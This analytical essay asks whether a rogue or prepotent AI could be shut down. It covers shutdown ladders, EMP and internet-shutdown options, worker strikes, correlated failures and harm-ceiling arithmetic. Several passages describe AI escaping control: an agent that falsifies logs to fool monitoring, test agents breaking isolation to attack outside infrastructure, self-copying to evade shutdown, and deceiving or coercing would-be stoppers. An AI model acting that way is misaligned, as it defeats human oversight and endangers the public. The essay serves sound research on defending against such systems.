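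A manipulator would still have some power, because the clause fixes what people want but doesn't make their beliefs true. In the ten-plan case, a system could persuade everyone to choose a plan it knows will fail. This would cut their chance of stopping it from 10% to zero, even though they all still agree that it must be stopped. The clause also grants agreement only to members of the collective, so if the collective is one state, the system can still rouse the rest of the world to defend the system.

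Under the feasibility reading, a persuasive system is clearly a prime candidate for unstoppable AI, because it prevents the agreement that every plan to stop it depends on. Any assessment of such a system should therefore give the result under both readings and estimate how much control people have already handed over to it.

### Whether people may use AI to stop AI

The clause concerns what a collective of humans could do, and humans now do a great deal with AI. In all four runs of the RAND exercise, at least some players argued that defending against AI-enabled attacks would probably require AI-enabled defences. Vermeer explores the more speculative idea of "hunter/killer" AI agents that track down and disrupt a rogue system.

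The case for counting help from AI is that people have always used tools, and no one expects a coalition to stop a machine without them. Excluding AI would also distort the result more each year. As institutions come to depend on AI for analysis, communication and engineering, people will be able to do less without it. More systems would then count as unstoppable because the test assumes that people lack the AI they actually use.

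The case against counting an AI helper as part of the human effort is that people may be unable to control it. Suppose people release a stronger AI system, which defeats the first and then transforms the Earth as it plans. Under the clause, replacing one transformation with another alters the impact but does not stop it. Critch and Krueger identify three human capabilities as essential when people delegate to AI: understanding how a system works and what it will do, instructing it, and keeping or regaining control when instruction fails. A workable test based on these capabilities is to count a helper as part of the human effort if the people using it could themselves stop it, within the same limits on harm and time that apply to the rest of the plan. Otherwise, the evaluator has two systems to assess and should not use the second as evidence that the first can be stopped.

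A controllable helper may still fail when people need it. It may share the rogue system's flaws if both come from the same developer, or it may depend on networks that the rogue system has taken over. Players in one run of a RAND game expected a rogue AI to have compromised much of the world's telecommunications. If a defensive system works 80% of the time when intact and there is a 30% chance that the attacker has already disabled it, its overall chance of success is 0.7 × 0.8, or 56%.

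Counting AI help can also change who is in the group. Many RAND players observed that AI talent is concentrated in private companies, and that the government might need to partner with them to analyse a hostile model quickly. If a state's best defence is a company's model, an evaluator who counts that defence is assessing the state and the company together, and has to ask whether the company would take part.

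## Listing the means and judging whether they would work

The claim that no effort could stop an AI system is false if even one plan would work, so an assessor needs to list the plans people might try and estimate how likely each one is to succeed. It makes sense to start with what one engineer could do and work up to what only many governments could do.

Each entry should name who acts, what they act on and what would have to be true for the plan to work. Plans like "just pull the plug" sound much more likely to work when their assumptions aren't written out. All the assumptions have to hold, so if a plan has four, and each has a 70% chance of holding given that the earlier ones do, the plan has a 24% chance of working.

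### From monitoring to the power grid

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, arranges the local and national measures in six escalating steps. Cutting the electricity comes last because it is the most costly and least precise measure.

| Step | Action | Who acts | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detect and monitor what the system is doing | Developer, or the firm that deployed it | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely enough |
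| 2 | Disconnect it voluntarily and revoke its credentials | Developer, cloud provider | It holds accounts or access keys that no human knows about |
| 3 | Shut down the model | Developer | Copies already run on machines outside the developer's control |
| 4 | Shut down the facility | Data centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time |
| 5 | Compel others to disconnect the facility from the internet | Network carriers, internet exchanges, operators of shared data centres | Many private parties control the connections, one missed connection matters, and the legal powers are untested or fit badly |
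| 6 | Disconnect the facility from the grid | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps it running, or the system uses computers outside the United States |

*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes how the US government ordered the developer Anthropic on 12 June 2026 to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. The publicly released one returned worldwide on 1 July. Shutting down a model is evidently feasible when the developer controls the servers and the model does not resist.

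The other event, in July, was less reassuring. Although OpenAI had meant to isolate about 1,200 agents from one another in an internal test, they found a way to communicate and reached the open internet. Seven hundred of them compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later, and until then had not connected the attack with anything it could shut down.

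Perez also analysed a much larger set of about 1,400 incidents of AI harm, which two language models coded independently. In roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents that remained after screening, nobody stopped the system. This figure is a poor estimate of how often a shutdown would fail in an emergency, because the set excludes systems stopped before they caused harm. Perez's breakdown of what was missing is more useful. It was mostly the legal authority to stop the system for informational, economic and societal harms, and mostly the technical capacity to do so for physical harms and for agents that act on their own.

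Colgan and colleagues illustrate their ladder with an invented agent that is only moderately capable. A mid-sized firm licenses a leading model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it on rented capacity in a shared data centre. The licence is an ordinary commercial contract that gives the original developer no operational control over the adapted agent or its hardware, so the developer cannot shut it down. Over several weeks the agent gains access to a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems, and creates so many credentials that nobody has a complete list of what to revoke. It also sends the firm false logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong.

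Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state authorities could lawfully cut off such a system's electricity quickly. Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026) attributes this to rules that do not provide for suddenly disconnecting an industrial facility, or for activity inside one building that endangers people thousands of miles away. If the private firms involved would not act voluntarily, officials would realistically have to go to court. A court might eventually order the disconnection, but by then the agent could have copied itself elsewhere.

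The legal gap extends beyond electricity. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments in the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam, and found binding requirements for stopping a system in only seven. None of the forty fully explains how to coordinate an interruption or when the system may resume. Colgan and colleagues object that current policy proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to carry out the decision.

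Even a lawful and prompt order to the utility to cut power might achieve little. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which data centres lost their connection to the grid and kept running on backup power. US officials rely on this capacity in ordinary emergencies. *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave* (Hale, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the Energy Department told data centres on the East Coast to use their generators and leave more grid power for residents' air conditioning. *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres* (Combs, 2026) describes an October order that authorised a distributor to direct large customers to backup power if necessary. Both measures take a facility off the grid but leave its computers on, so an order meant to stop an AI system would have to cover the generators too.

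These findings have limited bearing on prepotent AI because Colgan and colleagues study US domestic authority, leaving out international coordination, and consider only agents that cannot quickly re-establish themselves elsewhere. They acknowledge that some agents seem able to move rapidly to almost any device, and that shutting down a system is unlikely to work if it can relocate faster than people can detect it and issue an order. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so an escaped copy could run in places that are smaller, more numerous and harder to find than those where it could have been trained.

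They also chose a moderately dangerous system because officials might quickly disregard the legal obstacles in an emergency that threatened civilisation. A prepotent system would create such an emergency once people recognised it. On the literal reading, the legal finding hardly matters, since people in complete agreement could change the law or ignore it, though they would still have to deal with generators and hidden copies. On the feasibility reading, the law matters a good deal, especially in the early weeks, when stopping the system is easiest and officials have the least evidence that they need to.

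How far the system has spread usually matters more than the law. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) consider it relatively straightforward, technically, to shut down a system that runs only in data centres. If it has spread widely across personal computers, they say it is unclear whether anyone could shut it down, and finding the copies might be “effectively impossible”. When they grade the readiness of various controls on AI, inspecting data centres and restricting what runs in them get the highest grade, which means that no technological hurdle remains. Restricting consumer computers gets the lowest, which is for measures without a working prototype. If an assessor can find out only one thing about a system, it should probably be how small a computer the system can run on.

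### Measures with global reach

When copies of an AI could be anywhere, people often propose attacking something every copy needs, everywhere at once. Vermeer told Vox that in discussions of such scenarios "people throw out these wild options as viable possibilities". His *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (RAND, 2025) examines three of these options: a nuclear electromagnetic pulse, specialised AI tools and a shutdown of the global internet. It sets out the assumptions under which each would work.

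The electromagnetic pulse would come from nuclear weapons detonated in space. It would induce high voltages in wires and circuits on the ground, which can damage computers, telecommunications and power systems. Vermeer argues that four things would have to be true for the pulse to be a viable way to stop an AI system.

- **The pulse would disable enough equipment.** This is highly uncertain, because buildings weaken the pulse. Metal siding without windows reduces the field inside about tenfold, and large computing facilities may have similar protection. Vermeer sees no practical way to find out short of triggering a pulse.
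- **Enough weapons would be available.** One detonation can affect more than a million square kilometres, but the field is strong (above 75% of its peak) over only about 100,000, roughly the area of Iceland. Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States would take 50 to 100 detonations, and covering a tenth of the world's land about 150. They would also have to be staggered, since the atmosphere needs time to recover after each one. A short list of known data centres would require far fewer.
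- **The pulse would do more harm to the AI's efforts than to humanity's.** People would lose much of their own computing, communications and power.
- **Other nuclear powers would not retaliate.** Without credible warning, the operation would look exactly like a pre-emptive nuclear strike.

Vermeer thinks it may be extremely unlikely that all four hold, particularly if the effect has to be global. If people can identify specific targets, he expects other measures, such as cutting the power to a cluster of data centres, to do less damage.

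The comparison of harms is a good test for any drastic measure. Suppose people have a 30% chance of tracking down all of a system's copies by slower methods. A pulse would destroy half the copies, but it would also destroy the power and telecommunications that the search teams use, and their chance would fall to 20%. This kind of damage is separate from the suffering that counts against a cost ceiling. It lowers the probability of success, so it matters even on the literal reading, where there may be no ceiling.

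A global internet shutdown would aim to keep an AI system from spreading further and coordinating its copies. One of the three approaches Vermeer considers is for the largest network operators to withdraw the routes that carry traffic between networks, but the United States would need control of nearly all of these companies at once, and most are probably based abroad. Another is to disable the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. This looks easier, because nine of the twelve organisations that run its central servers are headquartered in the United States, and most lookups would probably fail within about a day. But website names exist for the convenience of humans, and a capable AI might use the numerical addresses instead.

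The remaining approach is to disconnect the physical links. There are more than 1,500 internet exchange points by one count, and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the busiest sites could disrupt most traffic, but satellites and private networks would still provide other routes. Vermeer believes that it would be physically impossible to disconnect everything quickly enough to help.

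All three approaches would contain the system without removing it. Gruetzemacher's *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) separates containment from "threat neutralisation" and warns that people who relax containment before neutralising the threat will face the original threat again. An estimate for an internet shutdown must therefore also include the chance that people could find and remove the contained copies, work they would have to organise without the internet.

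The specialised tools are "digital vermin", which would replicate across computers and use up the capacity that the rogue system needs, and the hunter/killer agents mentioned earlier. Vermeer considers these tools more likely to be effective than the other options, though highly speculative. A hunter has to be strong enough to beat an unconstrained opponent while staying under human control, and he suspects that these requirements may be mutually exclusive. An off switch built into the vermin would give the rogue system something to attack. But people could run their tools on whole data centres, while the rogue system might have to gather computing power from scattered devices.

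Vermeer concludes overall that existing technical tools are unlikely to be reliable or effective against an AI that has spread around the world. But he considered only three actions, which he chose because the United States could conceivably carry them out alone, at short notice and with global effect. The unanimity clause gives humanity many more options, and some of the obstacles he describes would disappear if everyone agreed.

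| Measure | Obstacles that worldwide agreement would remove | Obstacles that would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Electromagnetic pulse | Nuclear retaliation, reliance on one country's weapons | Shielded equipment, damage to people's own defences |
| Internet shutdown | Lack of control over foreign companies and sites | Routes the AI sets up for itself, the need to remove contained copies |
| AI tools | Refusal of access by the owners of computers | Whether a tool can be both strong enough and controllable |

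Agreement would help most with the internet shutdown. Vermeer writes that severing the physical links would take near-unanimous international agreement and thousands of people at hundreds of sites. Under the literal reading, humanity already agrees, and it could easily find a few thousand technicians. His doubts about whether they could work fast enough and whether the AI would find another route would still apply. Agreement would help less with the pulse, and might make it mostly unnecessary. If every computer owner wanted the system gone, people could switch off most machines by hand and would need a pulse only for those they could not find or reach.

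His paper therefore supports a fairly strong claim about what the US government could do alone at short notice, but a much weaker one about what humanity could do. Vermeer similarly expects that coordination and planning before a crisis could make other options available.

### Withdrawing labour and maintenance

People could also stop working for the system. Gruetzemacher lists five kinds of infrastructure on which an advanced AI depends: data centres, networks, power, factories and robots. He holds that a system needs all five to function globally, though some of them may be enough for it to survive in one region. All five currently depend on human workers. If everyone agreed to stop the system, they could stop delivering fuel for its generators, replacing its failed parts or making it new chips.

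Unlike the other plans, this one does not require anyone to know where the copies are, because hidden servers need electricity and spare parts too. It also does not require breaking into the system or understanding how it works. But people rely on the same power stations and factories, so the plan would cause great hardship, and an assessor has to check it against the cost ceiling like any other plan.

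Waiting for the machines to break down could also be very slow. If the power stays on and 10% of the remaining machines fail each year, 59% would still be running after five years, and it would take 22 years for the share to fall below 10%. Withholding fuel and electricity would work much sooner wherever the system cannot supply its own.

On the feasibility reading, enough people would also have to keep to the strike. If a system needed only 10,000 skilled workers, it could survive a strike supported by 99.9% of the world's eight billion people, because the remaining eight million might well include enough of them. Some people would work for pay, and others out of fear or conviction. Barnett and colleagues suggest publicity campaigns urging people not to cooperate with rogue systems, and identity checks at cloud providers, financial services and online job platforms to make it harder for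 an AI to rent servers or hire people.

Even a total strike might not work, depending on how much the system can do for itself. Vermeer assumes that an AI dangerous enough to threaten humanity in his scenario could survive and function without human maintainers. A strike could not stop such an AI, so his paper is no evidence about a system that still needs human technicians. Critch and Krueger's self-sustaining machine economy is at the opposite extreme from a system that needs them. For anything in between, an assessor should go through the five kinds of infrastructure and ask what would break first if nobody came to work, and whether the system could fix it.

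### When every plan on the list fails

Even if an assessor finds that each of these measures would probably fail, the system may still be stoppable, because the list may be missing a plan that works. Vermeer spends about sixteen pages analysing his three options and calls them a sample. He leaves out local measures such as cutting power to data centres, as well as strikes on infrastructure, high-powered microwaves, and attempts to deter, coerce or persuade the AI.

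Combinations make the list much longer. The six steps of the ladder, the three global options and a strike make ten measures, which can be combined in 1,023 ways, ignoring order. Most of those combinations are pointless, but some would work where each measure alone would fail. Cutting a facility's power may fail because the system copies itself elsewhere first, and disconnecting its network may fail because the system keeps running inside. Disconnecting the network and then cutting the power might succeed.

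The order of the global options also matters. Vermeer suggests starting with AI tools, then shutting down the internet to limit further spread, and keeping the pulse as a last resort. If the shutdown came first, it could prevent the tools from reaching the machines they are supposed to clean. He thinks this layered strategy would constrain a rogue system more effectively than any single measure, but might still not be enough.

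A failed search is still evidence, and its strength depends on how likely the search was to find a working plan if there was one. Suppose an assessor begins with even odds that such a plan exists, and carries out a search that would find it 60% of the time. If the search finds nothing, the probability that a working plan exists falls to

(0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5) ≈ 29%.

A search that would succeed 90% of the time would bring it down to 9%. A search by a few researchers working through published proposals is probably closer to the first case, or worse. If all of humanity agreed, it could put most of the world's engineers to work on the problem, with a great deal of AI to help them.

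As with the ten possible plans, an assessor should judge whether people would find a working plan, and recognise it as one, in time to carry it out. The assessor should not assume that somebody would think of something.

A better case for unstoppability would cover plans that nobody has thought of. Gruetzemacher's infrastructure list is a possible starting point. If an assessor could show that a system would keep enough data centres, network links, power, factories and robots whatever people did, then every plan to cut them off would fail, including the unlisted ones. That would be very hard to show for a system that rents its servers and buys its electricity from human companies. The argument would also not cover plans that change the system's behaviour, for example by exploiting a flaw in its software, and it would not apply to effects that no longer depend on the system, such as an epidemic.

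Gruetzemacher separates loss-of-control scenarios in which regaining control is "extremely costly" from those in which it is "impossible", and he holds that the impossible ones call for prevention rather than a response plan. If officials mistakenly put a system in the impossible category because a short list of plans had failed, they might stop looking for one that would work. When the evidence is a list of measures, it is safer to report which ones the assessor examined and how likely each is to succeed.

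### Failures with a common cause

An assessor who has a probability of failure for each plan also has to combine them. If *F*₁, *F*₂ and *F*₃ are the failures of three plans that people could try in turn, the probability that all three fail is

P(*F*₁) × P(*F*₂ given *F*₁) × P(*F*₃ given *F*₁ and *F*₂).

Multiplying the three probabilities of failure is correct only if the failures are independent, meaning that one plan's failure doesn't make the others more likely to fail. Independence is a reasonable approximation for, say, mechanical faults in different cities, but assuming it with a capable adversary can make a system look far easier to stop than it is.

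Colgan and colleagues describe four ways in which people could fail to stop a system before anyone resorts to the grid: the developer is unwilling, the developer is unable, the system has turned the developer's credentials and monitoring against the developer, or people cannot agree soon enough that control has been lost. They describe four failures together as “the situation an adversarial system would try to arrange”. An AI system could cause all four by persuading, deceiving or coercing the people who would otherwise act, by compromising the computers that would carry the order, or by falsifying the data that would prompt the order.

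A single cause can make several means fail. False monitoring data, for example, defeats detection directly and removes the reason to take any later step. A developer does not revoke credentials, and a judge does not issue an emergency order, when all the records show normal operation.

An assessor should estimate each step's chance of success in the situation where people would actually use it. Utilities routinely disconnect customers, but hardly ever when a customer's software is trying to prevent it. Officials would turn to the grid only after monitoring, credential controls, the developer and the data centre operator had all failed to stop the system. Those failures would suggest that the system is better hidden, more widely spread or more persuasive than anyone expected, so cutting the power would be less likely to work than it would have been at the outset.

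Several steps of a plan can fail from a common cause without anyone intending it. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) argue in *Load-Bearing*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, that AI is rapidly becoming integral to the core functioning of US critical infrastructure, and that adoption is outpacing the ability to guard against the risks. If a utility, a network carrier and an emergency agency all rely on one model, a fault in that model could disable three steps of a plan on the same day. If that model is the one people are trying to stop, their plan would depend on the system it is meant to shut down.

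Whether a failure is accidental or adversarial affects how likely the barriers against it are to fail together. Gruetzemacher writes that an adversary adapts to whatever people do, whereas an accidental loss of control, such as many automated systems competing for the same resources, ends when somebody breaks the connection between them. For accidents, he recommends automatic circuit breakers like those that halt stock markets. An assessor can treat two such breakers as nearly independent if they share no equipment or software. Two barriers against an adversary need more scrutiny, because the adversary will look for a way to defeat both.

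Expert opinions can be correlated too. Gruetzemacher reviewed Vermeer's paper before publication and builds on related work that Vermeer co-wrote. Vermeer also helped Smith and colleagues write up the RAND exercise. A forecaster therefore shouldn't count their papers as three independent judgments that existing tools are weak, though they may well all be right.

An assessor can compare the plans in pairs and ask what single event would defeat both. Revoking credentials and ordering a remote shutdown of a data centre may depend on the same control network, so whoever controls that network can block both. Technicians who open breakers by hand don't need the network, but they need someone they trust to tell them which breakers to open. A second plan that relies on different people, equipment and information from the first adds most to the chance of stopping a system.

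## Setting the limit on acceptable harm

A plan that stops an AI system may also kill people, ruin businesses or start a war. The definition of prepotent AI doesn't specify how much of this harm is acceptable, so the evaluator has to set a limit (B in the schema).

Without a limit on acceptable harm, the test can give absurd results. Suppose people could stop a system only by fighting a nuclear war that destroyed every large city, power station and data centre on Earth. Because they are able to fight that war, the system counts as stoppable. An official who reported that the system was stoppable without mentioning the war would mislead almost every reader.

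Setting the limit close to zero is no better, because switching off any profitable system costs its owner money and deprives its customers of a service. If no loss were acceptable, even software that recommends films would count as unstoppable. A limit of zero deaths is also too strict for large systems, because a shutdown that affects hundreds of millions of people will probably contribute to someone's death.

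The limit on harm also needs a unit. Most evidence on shutdowns measures harm in money, while people debating drastic plans usually talk about lives. Converting one into the other means putting a price on a life, which is contentious. It is simpler to set two limits, such as one million deaths and 5% of a year's world output, and require a plan to stay within both.

### Four ceilings

People who disagree about whether a plan does too much harm may be using different limits. The most permissive limit is **what humanity could survive**. It excludes only plans that would themselves end humanity or, in a stricter version, civilisation. This suits the purpose of the definition, since Critch and Krueger introduced prepotence to study extinction risk, and a plan that causes extinction doesn't protect against it. But it would allow a plan that killed seven billion people if the remaining billion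 could carry on. It also requires estimating how likely they would be to carry on, which nobody can do with much confidence.

How much harm would be justified in stopping an AI depends on what it would do if people left it alone. Fifty million deaths might be justified to prevent extinction, but not to prevent a recession. The limit also depends on whose lives are at stake. Vermeer thinks a nuclear electromagnetic pulse would make sense only against an AI that threatened the existence of humanity or of the US government. These two cases are very different, because a pulse that wrecked other countries' power grids to save the US government would harm many people who had little to gain from it.

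The limit could be set at the amount of harm people would accept if they were sure of the danger. That amount is a prediction about behaviour, and it can be higher or lower than what is justified. People may refuse a justified sacrifice because they would have to make it themselves, or accept an unjustified one because it would fall on foreigners.

People would usually accept much less harm **while in doubt**. This limit matters most in the early weeks of an emergency. In the RAND exercise that Smith and colleagues describe, officials and analysts had to recommend a response before they knew who or what was attacking.

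On the literal reading, the evaluator should use either no ceiling or the survival ceiling. On the feasibility reading, the evaluator should use one of the two ceilings based on acceptance, depending on how clear the danger is likely to be. The justified ceiling fits neither reading exactly, because it concerns what people ought to do. It is most useful to an official deciding which plans to prepare and defend in public.

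### What internet shutdowns have cost

Governments often cut off the internet during protests, wars and elections, so there is some evidence about the cost. The consultancy Deloitte, with funding from Facebook, estimated that a shutdown costs a highly connected country at least 1.9% of its daily GDP, compared with 1% for a country with medium connectivity and 0.4% for one with low connectivity. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre summarises the estimate in *New Report Reveals the Economic Costs of Internet Shutdowns*.

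Iran has since shut down the internet for much longer, first for 20 days in January 2026 and again from 28 February, when the war with the United States and Israel began, until 26 May. *The Economic Impact of Internet Shutdowns in Iran* (2026), by ASL19, a group that works on internet freedom for Iranians, estimates the loss at about $40 million a day by multiplying the country's daily output of $1.016 billion by the digital economy's 4% share. An official at Iran's Chamber of Commerce put the direct damage at $30–40 million a day and the total at $70–80 million. Another industry official, quoted in Iran Daily's *Shutdown shock*, put all losses at only $10–15 million.

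The highest of these figures is eight times the lowest. ASL19's calculation could be too high or too low, because it assumes that all digital business stops and no other business suffers. Tagat, Phokeer and Kreitem (2024), in *Net Loss*, suspect that older formulas overstate the cost because they may not account for other things that reduce output at the same time, such as the war in Iran. The Internet Society (2025) tries to isolate the effect by using elections and earlier shutdowns to predict when shutdowns will happen, then comparing the predictions with economic results. This works only if elections don't affect the economy in other ways, which is doubtful.

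Even $80 million a day is only about 8% of Iran's output, and the government kept the shutdown going for almost three months. But the harm probably grew as the shutdown went on. During the January shutdown, the government said that many online businesses could not survive more than three weeks offline, according to Reuters reports cited by the Australian broadcaster SBS. Because some firms would have closed permanently by the third month, a daily average from the first week would understate the daily cost by then.

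The government also exempted some of the people it needed. Under a programme called "Pro Internet", 91,000 holders of commercial cards were to be invited to register for access, while most of the public stayed offline. The Iranian case is therefore decent evidence of what a government will impose on its people, but little evidence of what the people would accept.

A worldwide shutdown would almost certainly cost more per person than a shutdown in one country. Applying Deloitte's 1.9% to a world economy of roughly $115 trillion a year gives about $6 billion a day. This is best treated as a minimum, because a country that goes offline alone can still buy food and medicine from suppliers with working computers, and a worldwide shutdown would leave no such suppliers. These estimates also exclude deaths.

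An internet shutdown might also fail and leave only more harmful options. In September 2026, an Iranian deputy minister said that if Starlink's satellite service spread widely, the state would no longer be able to cut off the internet in a crisis and would have to cut the electricity instead (Digital Impact Lab, 2026, *Iran Digital Pulse, September 2026*). People fighting an AI system that had found its own way around an internet shutdown could face the same choice.

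### What blackouts have cost, and might cost

On 28 April 2025, more than 50 million people in Spain and Portugal lost power. Most had it back within about ten hours, and the energy research group EPRINC (2025) says full restoration took fourteen hours. Estimates of the economic cost again vary widely. Spain's economy minister put it at no more than €800 million and a business association at €1.6 billion, according to Esade's *Are we prepared for the next blackout in Spain?*. The bank RBC estimated €2.25–4.5 billion.

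Early reports attributed five to eight deaths to the blackout, from causes such as failed home ventilators, generator fumes and candle fires. The true number was probably much higher. *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* compares recorded deaths with the number expected given the temperature, holidays and past trends. It finds 167 extra deaths in Spain over the following two days, particularly among women aged 85 and over, and no clear excess in Portugal. The estimate for Spain is uncertain, with a range of 28 to 300, but even the low end is several times the early count.

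If people worldwide had died at Spain's rate, the toll would have been about 27,000. A month without power would do more harm than seventy-two separate ten-hour blackouts, because hospital generators would run out of fuel, water pumps would stop and food would spoil. Multiplying the toll by 72, which gives about two million deaths, would therefore probably underestimate the harm. Spain and Portugal also restored power with help from the grids in France and Morocco, and no such help would be available in a worldwide shutdown.

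The evidence for longer outages comes from models. In *Business Blackout* (2015), the insurance market Lloyd's and the University of Cambridge's Centre for Risk Studies imagined a cyberattack that damages 50 generators and cuts power to 93 million people in the north-eastern United States. They assumed that exports from the affected area stop while the power is off, and that consumption and labour productivity fall by half. They used a model of the whole economy to estimate the effect on US output over five years.

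| Time until 90% of power returns | Equivalent days of total outage | Direct losses | Output lost over five years | Output lost per equivalent day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 3.8 | $61 billion | $243 billion | $64 billion |
| 3 weeks | 8.1 | $130 billion | $544 billion | $67 billion |
| 4 weeks | 13.8 | $223 billion | $1,024 billion | $74 billion |

Direct losses stay at about $16 billion per equivalent day in all three cases. Indirect losses grow faster, as supply chains fail and both businesses and investors go elsewhere. Part of this growth comes from Lloyd's assumption that the shock to market confidence doubles from each case to the next. The faster growth is plausible, but its exact rate is not very reliable.

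Lloyd's model estimates only the economic damage and gives no death toll, although the scenario includes heat deaths in nursing homes, failed hospital generators and a chemical leak that makes 10,000 people ill. Most of the United States also keeps its power throughout the scenario and can send help.

Claims about deaths in a very long outage are much less reliable. Peter Pry, who worked on electromagnetic pulse for a congressional commission, told Congress that a pulse or solar storm could kill up to nine in ten Americans through starvation, disease and social collapse. Power Magazine reported that the former CIA director James Woolsey gave a Senate committee two estimates of the share of the population that would die in an outage of a year or so, two-thirds and nine-tenths. According to The National Interest's *Millions of Americans Could Die*, Lowell Wood, a member of the commission, put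 the commission's estimate at "tens of millions, perhaps a great deal more", but added that most Americans would die.

The literature review *An assessment of threats to the American power grid* (2019) found no published model behind the 90% figure and could not trace it to a primary source. An evaluator should not use the figure as an estimate. Concluding that few people would die would be just as wrong, since nobody seems to have published a model showing that either.

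These claims also concern a damaged grid. The same review reports that replacing a large transformer took one to two years if it came from a US manufacturer, and nearly three if it came from abroad. If operators switch the grid off themselves, the transformers stay intact and the power can return once the danger has passed. Operators could also leave hospitals and water pumps connected, though the AI system might keep running anywhere that still has power. A deliberate shutdown and an electromagnetic pulse therefore need separate estimates of harm, even if both are listed as "cutting the power".

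### What people accepted in 2020

The COVID-19 restrictions are the best recent example of people almost everywhere accepting large sacrifices to avoid a danger. In early April 2020, about half of humanity was under orders or advice to stay at home. World output fell by about 3% that year, though forecasters had expected it to grow by about 3%. Before 2020, most people would probably have doubted that governments would close most of the world's schools within a few weeks.

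Much of this was voluntary. The economists Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson used phone records to compare customer visits to businesses in neighbouring parts of the United States with different rules. Visits fell by 60%, but legal restrictions explained only seven percentage points of the fall. People mostly stayed away because they were afraid of a disease that was already killing people around them. An AI system that had not yet hurt anyone might not frighten them, so the pandemic is better evidence of what people accept when they are fairly sure of a danger than of what they accept when they are unsure.

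The restrictions were also much milder than a worldwide shutdown of computers or electricity would be. Food supplies, power and hospitals kept running, and many people could work and study from home over the internet. A government that cut off the internet to stop an AI system would remove one of the main things that made staying at home bearable.

The burden of Covid restrictions also fell unevenly. Office workers could often keep their jobs and salaries, while street traders, cleaners and schoolchildren lost much more. People also became less willing to accept the restrictions over time. China kept the strictest controls of any large country for nearly three years, then abandoned them in December 2022, shortly after protests in several cities. A plan to stop an AI system could likewise be acceptable if it lasted a month but not if it lasted a year.

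### When a costly plan breaks even

One way to set the limit on acceptable harm is to compare expected deaths with and without a plan to stop the AI system. Suppose officials suspect that a system will kill everyone, about eight billion people. Shutting down power grids worldwide would kill 50 million people and have a 30% chance of stopping the system. Let *q* be the probability that the threat is real, *H* the number of deaths from the plan, *D* the number of deaths from the threat, and *e* the probability that the plan works.

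If officials do nothing, the expected number of deaths is *qD*. If they carry out the plan, it is about *H* + *q*(1 − *e*)*D*. The plan therefore saves lives on average if

*q* > *H* / (*eD*) = 50 million / (0.3 × 8 billion) ≈ 2.1%.

This counts some people twice, because it includes those killed by the shutdown again among the deaths that follow if the shutdown fails. The exact condition is *q* > *H* / (*eD* + (1 − *e*)*H*). The correction hardly matters here, but it would matter if the plan itself killed a large share of humanity.

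| Deaths from the plan | Chance that it works | How likely the threat must be |
|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 30% | 2.1% |
| 50 million | 3% | 17% |
| 500 million | 30% | 18% |
| 7.2 billion | 30% | 97% |

The last row applies the disputed 90% figure to the whole world. The evidence on long blackouts is so poor that a reasonable estimate of the deaths from a grid shutdown might run from a few million to several hundred million. The break-even probability would then range from well under 1% to more than 10%.

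The calculation also compares the grid shutdown only with doing nothing. Suppose officials could instead close the large data centres, which would kill 10,000 people and have a 20% chance of working, and they have time for only one plan. The grid shutdown is ten percentage points more likely to succeed than closing the data centres, and it is worth the extra deaths only if the threat is more than 6.2% likely.

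The relevant probability is the chance that this particular system will kill everyone unless somebody stops it. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) cites a survey in which more than a third of AI researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. This finding is a reason to take the general danger seriously, but it does not show that any given system has a 2.1% chance of causing extinction next month.

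Under this approach, the justified ceiling on harm varies with each plan's chance of success. If the threat is 10% likely, a plan with a 30% chance of success could justify up to roughly 250 million deaths, while one with a 3% chance could justify only about 25 million. An evaluator who applies the same ceiling to every plan will allow some that are not justified or exclude some that are.

### Why governments might still refuse

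Suppose officials believe the threat is 5% likely to be real, well above break-even. The grid shutdown would save people only if the threat is real and the plan works, and the probability of both is 0.05 × 0.3, or 1.5%. There is a 98.5% chance that the shutdown would kill 50 million people and save nobody. Few leaders would give that order, and those who did could probably never prove they had been right.

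They would also have good reason to distrust the 5%. Nobody has a record of past AI extinction threats that would show how often such warnings are correct, and an honest adviser might not be able to say whether the true figure is 5% or 0.5%. At the lower figure, the shutdown would kill about four times as many people as it could be expected to save. Acting on every warning at the break-even point would mean an average of 48 shutdowns for each real threat.

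Governments also answer mainly to their own citizens. If most of the deaths would occur in countries with few generators and little stored food, their governments might refuse to take part even if the plan would save lives overall. Other governments might wait, hoping someone else would act.

Expected deaths are an incomplete guide. Many people think killing someone is worse than failing to save them, especially if the person killed has not agreed to the risk. On that view, a government may not kill 50 million people merely because it expects to save 51 million. The calculation also leaves out the poverty and disorder that survivors would face, and it may leave out some deaths. A 1% chance that the shutdown leads to a war that kills four billion people, for example, adds 40 million expected deaths and raises the break-even point to just under 4%.

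Extinction would also prevent all future generations from existing, which favours acting sooner. Critch and Krueger quote the researcher Jason Matheny's warning that "we may unjustifiably discount the value of future lives". Counting even ten times as many lives lost would lower the break-even point to about 0.2%. But if the number of future lives counted is large enough, almost any suspicion would justify almost any shutdown, which is a good reason not to base the decision on a single calculation.

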